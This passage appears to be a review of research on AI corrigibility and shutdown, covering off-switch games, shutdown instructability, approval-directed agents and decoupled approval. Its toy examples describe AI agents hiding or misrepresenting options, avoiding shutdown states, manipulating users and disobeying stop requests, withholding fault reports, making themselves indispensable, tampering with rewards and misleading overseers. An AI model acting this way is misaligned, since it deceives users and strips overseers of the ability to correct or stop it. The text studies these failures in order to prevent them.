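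After reading the summary, she sees a choice between an average of 4 and 0, and picks the better setting about 98 percent of the time. After reading the manual, she almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her choices are worth about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual. Many users would be glad of the summary, but the assistant chose it because of a prediction about her mistakes. If that prediction is wrong, she has lost information with no benefit.

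An assistant that knows something the human doesn't can also have a reason to hide things. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can tell which will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. She learns more from the shortened list than from the full one if she knows that the assistant does this, but otherwise she only loses options.

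The assistant may even misrepresent a user's options to find out what she wants. In one example, both available computers are of the same general type, and the assistant makes one look like a different type to see which type she prefers, so that it can choose for her later. Emmons and colleagues prove that free and unlimited communication in both directions removes the need for these tricks, but they note that real messages take time and effort, and people may misunderstand them.

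They also simulated a user choosing among five products. She knew one part of each product's value, the assistant knew the other part for two of the products, and the assistant could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding that many wasted what she knew. An assistant with no private information only made the outcome worse by hiding products.

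### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A perfectly rational human doesn't guarantee deference either, if she and the agent see different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

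| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The user benefits here when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

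If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in all four cases, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always wait for the human without loss. They also prove that an agent never needs to wait if the human can tell it everything she has observed, which is less reassuring for anyone who wants her to keep the decision.

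Partial improvements in communication can make the assistant wait for the user's decision less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, under the best joint plan the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she decides less often. In another game, giving the assistant one more message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

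These results assume that the payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues doubt that it usually does. If the human also values making the decision herself, the higher average payoff may not be an improvement. They also consider a user who ignores what the assistant's choice to wait reveals about the code. Giving this user better information can lower the shared payoff, so the assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

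### A mistaken model of what people want

So far the agent has had accurate beliefs about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the agent's programmers have made a mistake. In the paper's main example, a safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth 2 if people have one set of preferences and −50 if they have another, and the two sets are equally likely. In one case in ten, a sign error in the code makes the agent calculate the −50 as +54.

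An agent with the error thinks the risky plan is better under both sets of preferences, so learning which set people have can't change its choice. Telling it to stop doesn't help, because it treats the instruction only as evidence about those preferences. In 5 percent of cases, the agent carries out the risky plan when the plan is worth −50. This reduces the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy the human could use gives a positive average.

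Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down if someone tells it to while it is in a state where the button works. People can now order the safe plan, and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. The average rises to 0.9. But if another route to the risky plan avoids the button state, the faulty agent takes it, and the average becomes negative again. The agent never disobeys a shutdown order, but it believes that people occasionally give the wrong order, so it avoids the only state where they could shut it down.

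These games use a sign error, but Carey says that a mistaken prior (the beliefs an agent starts with) would cause the same problems. For example, an agent that starts out certain that people don't have some preference will never learn that they do, however often they press the button.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had studied a similar weakness. They found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. They therefore favour models with too many features over models with too few. They also suggest that the robot obey every order for a trial period, check how well its model predicts those orders, and keep obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey replies with the example of a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts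 every order perfectly during the trial, and then keeps choosing the bad action.

Carey concludes that the shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally one small module that engineers can verify. The agent would also need some incentive to keep the module and none to damage or avoid it, even when the rest of its code contains errors. He thinks such a system could fit within CIRL but doesn't construct one.

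### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent in the off-switch game waits because it expects the human's decision to be evidence of whether its plan is good. Suppose the human judges perfectly, and a good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −10. Waiting is then better than acting by 10(1 − p), where p is the agent's confidence that its plan is good. The difference is 4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.1 when p is 0.99. If asking the human uses up more than 0.1 in time or effort, an agent with p = 0.99 won't ask.

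An agent may still be unsure what the human wants after it has learned all it can from her. Her decision can then no longer reduce its uncertainty, so it has no further reason to let her decide. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference, after an entry on the website Arbital. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn any more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward equalled the average of its remaining guesses.

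In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about what she wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. In the running example, waiting for a judge who is right 90 percent of the time is worth 5. If the robot could reach the right answer 95 percent of the time by studying her past choices, acting on the result would be worth 5.5.

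Milli and colleagues studied how obedience changes as a robot learns from a human's orders. Each time the human gives an order, the robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then chooses an action. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly from her orders.

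If the robot has learned correctly, this disobedience serves her, at least by the model's measure. A driverless car, for example, should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but stop a child from switching to manual driving by accident. This result is dangerous when combined with Carey's, because a robot whose model can't represent what she wants may become confident in the wrong answer and stop deferring just when she needs the switch. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about agents that are uncertain of their goals.

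Milli and colleagues recommend that robots lean towards obedience for now, since robots' models of people will certainly contain errors. In one of their methods, the robot infers the preferences that make a person's orders so far most likely. This robot follows the person's first order if any preferences it can represent would justify it. But in their simulations, this robot also became less obedient as it received more orders.

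### Neth's criticism

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the off-switch game doesn't achieve what its designers hoped. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance she says yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average.

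Her answer might be misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking if ε is more than about 1.2 percent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking.

This is consistent with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth explains that deferring differs from learning because Rob has to do what Alice says. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose, listening would never hurt in expectation, but Rob might ignore her answer. With an error rate of 2 percent, a "no" still leaves a 15.5 percent chance that she would like the hotel. Rob would book it anyway, because she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and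 lose only 5 on average if she didn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can make a robot stop deferring. Neth argues that this weakens part of the game's appeal, which was that designers who couldn't write down the right goal could rely on the agent to defer. If deference depends on the agent's prior beliefs about people's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

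One could reply, as Milli and colleagues had already argued, that an agent shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes. Neth agrees that ignoring Alice can be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But if Rob has a strange prior, the same reasoning could lead it to carry out, without asking anyone, a plan against climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also doubts that designers could solve the problem by making the agent assume people never mislead it, because an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at many real tasks.

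His other objection is that an agent might not value information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. Neth argues that if there is any such chance, however small, the agent should refuse information in some situation.

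The updating argument shows that the guarantee can fail, but not that it would fail often. Neth replies that one failure could be irreversible, and that proponents of CIRL have given no good reason to think failures would be rare. His reply is more convincing for misleading answers, which people often give, than for errors in updating. He also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants a proof of safety, because strong assumptions about an agent allow interesting proofs but may not fit the agents people build, while weak assumptions fit more agents but prove little.

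Neth also mentions a problem that he sets aside. Good's theorem assumes that gathering information doesn't change what anyone wants, but Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences. Rob could then have a reason to make them easier to satisfy. Letting Alice switch Rob off wouldn't remove that reason, because if she came to want what Rob was already planning, she wouldn't want to stop it.

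## Requiring that the human can judge well

An operator can have full control of the off switch and still be unable to use it well. The indifferent agents misled her for a tiny gain, and Neth's assistant had a reason to change what Alice wanted until she no longer objected. Carey and Everitt therefore make the human's judgement part of their definition of a controllable agent. Under it, the agent must have no motive to steer the human, and its policy must also ensure that she asks for a shutdown whenever she needs one.

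### Two decisions and a request

In their model, the agent first makes a decision, D₁, which covers everything it does before the human decides, including what it tells her. She then makes a request, H, which is again 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "carry on". The agent then makes a second decision, D₂, about whether to comply. S is 0 if the agent and any helpers it has created have actually shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as neutral.

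D₂ and S are separate because an agent can try to stop and fail, for instance if its helpers keep running. The human might also pull the plug, and then S doesn't depend on D₂. Unlike the off-switch game, the model lets the human behave in any way, however irrational. It covers only one request, but Carey and Everitt treat it as a snapshot of a longer interaction, in which D₁ stands for everything the agent has done so far.

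Their example is a chatbot rewarded in training for the time people spend talking to it. A user is equally likely to value the conversation or to dislike it. If the chatbot carries on, she gets 1 if she values the conversation and −1 if she dislikes it. If it stops, she gets 0. Without manipulation, she asks it to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation. If the chatbot manipulates her, she instead asks it to stop exactly when she values the conversation. The chatbot can also ignore her request, for example by opening a new chat window.

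### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The agent must shut down with probability 1 if an outside intervention sets the request to "shut down". This rules out the new chat window and helpers that keep working after the agent stops. Because the condition uses do(·), it covers requests that the human would never make under the agent's policy. A weaker version requires only that P(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0, so that the agent never disobeys a request that actually arises. If a user is certain never to ask a chatbot to shut down, a chatbot that would ignore such a request passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one.

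Obedience does nothing about an agent that talks her out of asking. For that, let x be what she has observed when she decides, and let U₀ be the utility she would get if something outside forced the agent to shut down. She is vigilant if, for what she has observed,

E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0.

This formally states the vigilance that the results on indifference assumed. The agent ensures vigilance if its policy makes the human vigilant with probability 1. The expected values depend on the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later, and not on what the human believes about that policy. So a user is not vigilant if she fails to stop a chatbot whose actual plans make continuing worse in expectation than stopping, even if she has good reasons to trust it.

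A person can be vigilant and still make unnecessary requests. Someone who always asks for a shutdown is vigilant, however little she knows. If she knows more about what the agent will do, she can stay vigilant while stopping it less often.

An agent can satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent rebuilds the controls of an electricity network so that nobody else can operate them. Leaving it on is now worth −10 to the operator, because it runs the network badly, but switching it off is worth −100, because the lights go out. A fully informed operator leaves it on. She is vigilant, and the agent would obey if she asked, yet she is worse off than if she had never used it. Carey and Everitt exclude this case by requiring the agent to be cautious:

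E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Shutting the agent down must leave the human no worse than neutral on average. The network agent fails this condition because E[U₀], her expected utility after a shutdown, is −100. It would meet the condition if it kept the old controls in working order, or handed the network back safely as part of shutting down.

Caution is measured as an average, so a cautious agent can still be indispensable on some days. Suppose that on nine days in ten a shutdown leaves the operator with 20, thanks to work the agent has already finished, and on the tenth it leaves her with −100. The average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the agent counts as cautious, even though she wouldn't dare to switch it off on the tenth day.

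### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof considers each thing, x, that she might have observed. If continuing is worse than stopping given x, she asks for a shutdown because she is vigilant, and the agent shuts down because it is obedient. Her expected utility is then exactly E[U₀ | x]. If continuing is no worse than stopping, E[U | x] is at least E[U₀ | x] already. Multiplying each case by its probability and adding them up gives

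E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. (The agent's second decision comes after she has made her observations, so forcing a shutdown doesn't change how likely each x is.) Obedience and vigilance thus ensure that she does at least as well as if she had shut the agent down every time, and caution ensures that shutting it down every time would have been acceptable.

These conditions set a minimum and don't make the agent useful. An agent can meet all of them by always shutting down at once, provided that stopping it does no harm.

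The conditions cover much of what Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible agent. An obedient agent has to keep the connection between the request and the shutdown working, and its helpers have to stop too. But Soares and colleagues also said that the agent should not try to manipulate its programmers, which concerns its intentions. Carey and Everitt define everything by behaviour and its consequences, so a tester wouldn't need to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises anything. Whether an agent meets their definition also depends on the user, so the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an alert user but not with a distracted one.

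### Manipulating the user and then disobeying her

The chatbot can manipulate the user or leave her alone, and it can do what she asks or the opposite. The formulas in the example give these results:

| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Stops whenever continuing would be worse | Her average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | No | −0.5 |
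| Leave her alone, do the opposite | No | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

A chatbot that manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks, serves her as well as an honest, obedient one. The two reversals cancel out, so the conversation continues exactly when she values it.

She is vigilant even though the chatbot does the opposite of what she asks. Vigilance requires her to ask for a shutdown only when continuing would be worse under the agent's actual policy. This chatbot stops by itself whenever she dislikes the conversation, so she never has to ask. The chatbot is not shutdown instructable because it is disobedient.

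Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it is certain to shut down whenever E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], whether or not the human asks it to. Both of the chatbots that score 0.5 are shutdown aligned. The property appeals to designers because shutdown instructability requires constant human supervision, which is impossible in many settings. Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned. Nearly the same proof shows that any agent that is both cautious and shutdown aligned gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

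Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must ensure that the human is vigilant and obey every request that actually arises, if it meets three other conditions: it doesn't always shut down, its own decision determines whether it shuts down, and it is sufficiently unsure of what she wants. The last condition means, roughly, that if she might ask it to stop, or might fail to ask when she should, nothing the agent observes lets it rule out that stopping is better. An agent this uncertain can't safely replace her judgement with its own, but one that can work out her wishes by other means can be shutdown aligned without obeying her.

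An agent that relies on working out a user's wishes can also get them wrong. In another example, a user prefers one of three actions, and the agent can manipulate her so that she may misreport her preference, then try to infer her real preference from the report. If the agent correctly models how manipulation affects her, she gets a utility of slightly more than 2/3 on average. If its model is wrong, she gets −2/3. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she reports gives her 2/3 under either model. Carey and Everitt use the example to criticize cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which can choose the manipulative policy because that policy scores slightly better when the agent's model is right.

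### When the person changes her mind

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't obstruct them, whatever they turn out to want. A commenter, Michael Dennis, conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way for an agent to avoid obstructing people. Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction using a set of possible changes in the human's utility function, each with a matching change in how she behaves. An agent is non-obstructive if, after every one of these changes, the human's expected utility E[U] is at least E[U₀], what it would have been if the agent had shut down.

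The definition needs a restriction, because someone who changes her mind might also stop paying attention. A change "preserves vigilance" if she remains vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

One direction of the proof is short. An obedient agent shuts down on request whatever the human wants, so changing her wishes can't make it disobedient. She is still vigilant by assumption, so the first part of the earlier proof applies again. For the other direction, suppose there is some chance that the agent disobeys her, or that she fails to request shutdown when she should. Carey and Everitt construct a utility function that assigns an enormous loss to exactly that failure. If those were her values, she would have been better off shutting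 the agent down.

This means that a user who comes to dislike conversations she used to enjoy can rely on the honest, obedient chatbot to stop when she asks, even if it hasn't noticed that she has changed. The manipulative, disobedient chatbot serves her only while she keeps asking for the opposite of what she wants. Carey and Everitt consider a user who wants the chatbot to do as she says. The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite, so she gets −1, when shutting it down would have given her 0. Shutdown alignment therefore doesn't guarantee non-obstruction.

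But non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The agent that rebuilt the electricity network is non-obstructive, because leaving it on really is better than switching it off. An agent can make every option worse and still leave a person able to act on a change of mind.

### Influence that the conditions allow

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable agent can still manipulate people. It can influence the human's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile. For instance, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate her into being vigilant. Someone who always asks for a shutdown counts as vigilant, so an agent could meet the condition by frightening her into doing so. Soares and colleagues ruled out an incentive to cause the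 button press, but Carey and Everitt's conditions don't forbid the agent from causing it.

They do claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the human or by withholding information, but their definitions support only a weaker claim. Suppose the warehouse robot has a brake fault on 10 percent of days. A day's work is worth 1 to the operator if the brakes are sound and −5 if they are faulty, and a shutdown is worth 0. If the robot reports its faults, she stops it on the faulty days and averages 0.9. If it never reports them, her screen is always clear, and a day's work is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. That is more than a shutdown is worth, so she counts as vigilant even though she never asks for one. The silent robot is shutdown instructable, although it has avoided every shutdown she would have wanted and reduced her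 average benefit by more than half.

If a faulty day were worth −20, continuing when the screen is clear would be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, and an operator who trusted the screen would not be vigilant. The conditions therefore rule out withholding information when doing so makes continuing worse than stopping on average, given what she can see. They don't require the agent to give her the information she needs to make the best decision.

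### Maximising a score within limits

The definition leads directly to an algorithm, which Carey and Everitt call constrained optimisation. Designers choose any score, R, for the agent's task, and the agent selects the policy with the highest E[R] among those that satisfy

- P(she is vigilant) = 1
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- E[U₀] ≥ 0.

If at least one policy meets all three constraints, constrained optimisation produces a policy that is shutdown instructable by definition. The score makes the agent useful, and the constraints keep it from undermining the human's judgement to get a higher score. In the appendix example where both kinds of indifference failed, the agent manipulated the operator for a gain of γ. Constrained optimisation would rule out that policy however large γ was, because the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown when she needs one.

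Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility, so designers would need to know U and have an accurate model of the world to check the constraints directly. But if they knew U, they could simply build an agent that maximises it, and the human's instructions would be much less useful, though Carey and Everitt note that shutdown instructability could still help if she changed her mind. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, so Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that takes the true function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

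Carey and Everitt suggest some partial substitutes. Debates and explanations could help the human to judge, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help to detect lies. Designers could make an agent more cautious by penalising actions that have large or irreversible effects, or that limit which other tasks anyone could do later. These penalties don't require full knowledge of the human's values. Obedience can also be defined without referring to her values, but it requires a definition of shutdown, which researchers have given little attention. Cutting the power is enough to shut down a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and it would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return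 control to the user.

The substitutes would also have to work every time, since the definition requires vigilance with probability 1. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short. They require this because of the theorem on non-obstruction, in which a single possible lapse is enough to make the agent harmful under some set of values. A weaker guarantee is possible if there is a limit on how bad a lapse can be. If the chance that she fails to ask when she should, or that the agent disobeys her, is at most ε, and continuing is never worse than stopping by more than B, then the proof gives E[U] ≥ −εB for a cautious agent. For example, if ε is 1 percent and B is 100, her expected utility can't fall below −1. If B is the loss from human extinction, the guarantee is too weak to be useful unless ε is almost 0.

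In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says that there is still no theory of how to assure vigilance. In particular, nobody has shown how to give an AI system an incentive to supply everything its overseer needs to stay vigilant. He also describes a practical obstacle to one of the substitutes. To train a recommender system not to manipulate its users' preferences, designers need either the system's own causal model of how it affects those preferences or data on how the preferences would develop naturally. But most advanced systems at the time didn't use explicit causal models, and the data can be expensive. Even if a system has learned the relevant causes and effects, this knowledge may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

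### Later definitions and methods

Some later researchers have preferred weaker definitions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first resists for a while or inappropriately influences the decision. The paper acknowledges that shutdown instructability is stronger and more nuanced, but uses a simpler property because that makes it easier to study when good behaviour in one setting will carry over to a new one. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem applies only in specified circumstances and leaves out non-deception and the repair of safety measures. An agent could meet his requirements and still give its operator poor grounds for deciding.

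*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also by Nayebi, restates obedience, vigilance and caution in a more general game. It treats corrigibility and net benefit as logically independent, so a proof of one doesn't establish the other. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then disobeys her benefits her without being corrigible, while an honest, obedient agent with a careless operator can be corrigible without producing a net benefit.

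The paper also argues that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across every environment where the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward. Shutting down earns 0 from then on, while tampering replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything the task offers, so an agent that maximises its total reward has every reason to tamper and then stay switched on. This result favours designs like constrained optimisation, which keep the safety conditions separate from the task score, though it doesn't show that such an agent would misbehave where it can't tamper. Nayebi's alternative is to rank several utilities in strict order of priority. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that his framework doesn't rely on the agent being unsure what people want.

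Another method keeps a single reward but changes what it measures. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the agent's reward for each action depends on how well the action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates and shutdowns, with a bonus for accepting them. In the paper's grid-world test, the reward for accepting a shutdown signal was 8 higher than for rejecting it. The agent considered only its immediate reward, so it had no reason to arrange future shutdowns to collect the bonus. With all the shutdown tiles working, it accepted shutdown 89 percent of the time, while an agent with a large fixed reward for shutting down accepted 9 percent of the time. With the tiles disabled, the transformed agent always reached its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* also reports that, in tests of the method on language models that write code, the models accepted changes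 to their goals and still performed well when no change came.

These results are more about whether the agent obeys than whether it watches for problems. The transformed agent may readily accept a person's decision about whether to stop it. But like a causally indifferent agent, it gains nothing from giving a warning that only helps the person make that decision.

Vigilance also takes the person's time. *The Oversight Game* concerns when a human should check an agent's actions if she can check only some of them. Its approach doesn't require the agent to learn her reward function. When she should check and how well she judges what she sees are different questions, but they affect each other. An overseer with little time can remain vigilant by stopping the agent whenever she hasn't been able to check it, but she then loses much of its useful work. To stop it less often while staying as vigilant,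 she needs reports she can absorb quickly, and the agent will usually write them.

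## Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. A designer could use this approach to give a robot a reason to write good reports for its operator. Paul Christiano proposed such agents in a 2014 essay, which also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*.

### What the overseer would say on reflection

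For each action it could take, Christiano's agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate that action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she understood the current situation and had a few hours to think. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The overseer doesn't actually rate anything, so she can oversee many agents at once. The imagined overseer can spend hours on a choice the agent makes in a fraction of a second, with help from powerful computers and a staff of assistants. She can also judge much smaller decisions than a real supervisor would have time for. With a chess program, for instance, she could rate which lines of play it explores as well as its final move.

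An approval-directed robot has no score of its own that falls when somebody switches it off. It will omit a cracked brake line from its report only if it predicts that its operator would rate the omission above an honest report, and an operator who understood the state of the brakes wouldn't. It also has no reason to damage its brakes so that it can report the damage, unlike a robot rewarded for each fault it reports.

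Christiano gives three main reasons for preferring this design to one that pursues a goal. First, he expects it to fail gracefully. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the error, but an agent whose overseer is too apathetic to rate actions carefully does its job half-heartedly, and people soon notice. Second, the design avoids locking in early decisions. When something unforeseen happens, the agent does what the overseer would approve of at that point, which can include correcting flaws in its own reasoning or changing its overseer. Third, the overseer and the agent can improve together. People could start with a simple agent, have it advise them on how to oversee a more capable one, and repeat the process.

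The way the overseer rates actions also affects which risks the agent takes. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano suggests that she rate actions by what the agent knew at the time, or make her ratings reflect the stakes. If she gave a needless detour 0.995 and still gave 0 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the detour's expected rating would be about 0.995, above the 0.99 for driving, and the agent would take the detour.

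The agent would fail less gracefully if its designers specified the wrong overseer by accident. That overseer might approve of actions that look reasonable to the people in charge, since otherwise they would find the error and fix it, so the agent would have a reason to deceive them. Christiano thinks a failed attempt to specify one person is unlikely to produce another equally capable one. A reader of the essay worried instead about the freedom to change overseers, because a manipulator would need to fool the overseer only once, to persuade her to hand over the role.

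### Recorded ratings and present judgement

"Maximise the overseer's approval" can describe two very different agents. One tries to get high ratings into the record, so it gains from anything that leads her to enter them, including deceiving her. The other scores each plan by what she would think of it now, before the plan has had any effect on her. In the notation used earlier, the two agents maximise

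recorded approval: E[rating she later enters | do(action)]

present judgement: E[rating she would give the action now, if she understood it].

Suppose the warehouse robot has found the cracked brake line and has three options, with these illustrative ratings:

| What the robot does | Rating she enters tonight | Her present judgement, if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Says nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
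| Wins her over until she approves of everything | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a robot honestly reports a fault, and its user rates it 0.6 that night because the report lost her a day's work. A robot that maximises the ratings she records will influence her until she approves of everything, while one that chooses what she would approve of now if she were informed will report the fault. A model trained on the ratings its users enter is learning from their recorded approval rather than their informed judgement.

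In 2018, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski compared this with an older problem, wireheading. An agent built to maximise the output of its utility function can do so by editing the function to produce a huge number. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan, including plans to edit the function, with its current function. The edit then scores badly because it does nothing for what the agent currently values. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, a person supplies the number, and the agent can raise it by manipulating her. Approval-direction applies the same solution to the overseer, so that she judges a plan to brainwash her before she has been brainwashed.

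A careless implementation can turn one design into the other. Christiano describes an agent that learns from examples of ratings, which the overseer may enter long after the action. A clever agent would work out that "approval" means whatever she eventually enters. He argues that it still wouldn't try to manipulate her, because it only predicts her rating of each action and picks the action with the highest, without considering how each action would change her ratings. But its prediction depends partly on what it expects itself to do. An agent that already expected to win her over would predict that she will come to approve of being won over, which would give it a reason to do so. Christiano says he wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high.

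The words "if informed" in the table are also important, because an operator who hasn't heard about the brakes would see nothing wrong with a report that leaves them out. The agent has to predict how someone would judge the report if they knew everything the agent knows. If the designers train that prediction on ratings from an uninformed operator, the agent will learn to do what she approves of in her ignorance.

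### Searching for plans that mislead the judge

Even an overseer nobody has tampered with makes mistakes, and a search for the plan she rates highest tends to find them. Another reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer that simulates the overseer perfectly, describes every possible plan to the simulated copy, and carries out the one the copy rates highest. The plans would include a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the copy into approving of it.

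Christiano replied that this happens only if the agent searches over whole sequences of actions. If the overseer rates one action at a time, the search can find only single actions that win her approval. He added that the harm would come from describing the plan to her, and that carrying it out wouldn't necessarily have bad consequences.

The risk of misleading the overseer rises steeply with the length of the plans she evaluates. Suppose one description in a million misleads her, and the agent has 100 possible actions at each step. If it submits the 100 single actions, the chance that any of them misleads her is about 0.01 percent. But there are 10 billion five-step plans, and at the same error rate about 10,000 of them would mislead her. Longer descriptions also leave more room for persuasion, so the true number would probably be higher.

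Christiano accepts that a single action can still mislead the overseer if the agent considers enough possible actions. He says the overseer should ideally be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. His later research programme, iterated amplification, aimed to achieve this by having AI systems help her judge their successors.

He also proposed applying approval-direction inside the agent, to its choice of which calculations to do when predicting what the overseer would say. If the agent chooses calculations because they help it find highly rated actions, it has acquired a goal after all, and looking for the overseer's blind spots serves that goal. Under internal approval-direction, it does a calculation only because she would approve of its doing so. She presumably wouldn't approve of a search for reports that exploit her blind spots, so the agent doesn't run one.

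This can't continue indefinitely, because working out whether she would approve of a calculation is itself a calculation. At the lowest level, an approval-directed program just executes its next instruction, as a goal-directed program does. A reader objected that internal approval-direction only moves her mistakes down a level. The objection seems right, but internal approval-direction may still help, since "should you look for ways to fool me?" is easier to answer correctly than "is this report complete?". Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goals inside it. In 2014, he doubted that training by trial and error could produce one, since it gives designers little control over a system's internal workings, but he later changed his mind.

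### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns from feedback on what it has just done. If the action interfered with the feedback, the agent learns from the corrupted version. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a small change to prevent this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one of them and asks the overseer about the other, then adjusts its policy using her answer about the action it didn't carry out. (The two draws may happen to coincide.)

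Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes separately from the action it asks her to rate, and it currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. The agent receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working scores 1 higher, as it does in her true ratings.

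Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for policy gradients, a family of methods that make an action more likely in proportion to its rating. If tampering changes every action's rating by the same amount, it does not affect the expected change in the policy. They also prove that a version based on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, eventually learns to take the action with the highest true approval.

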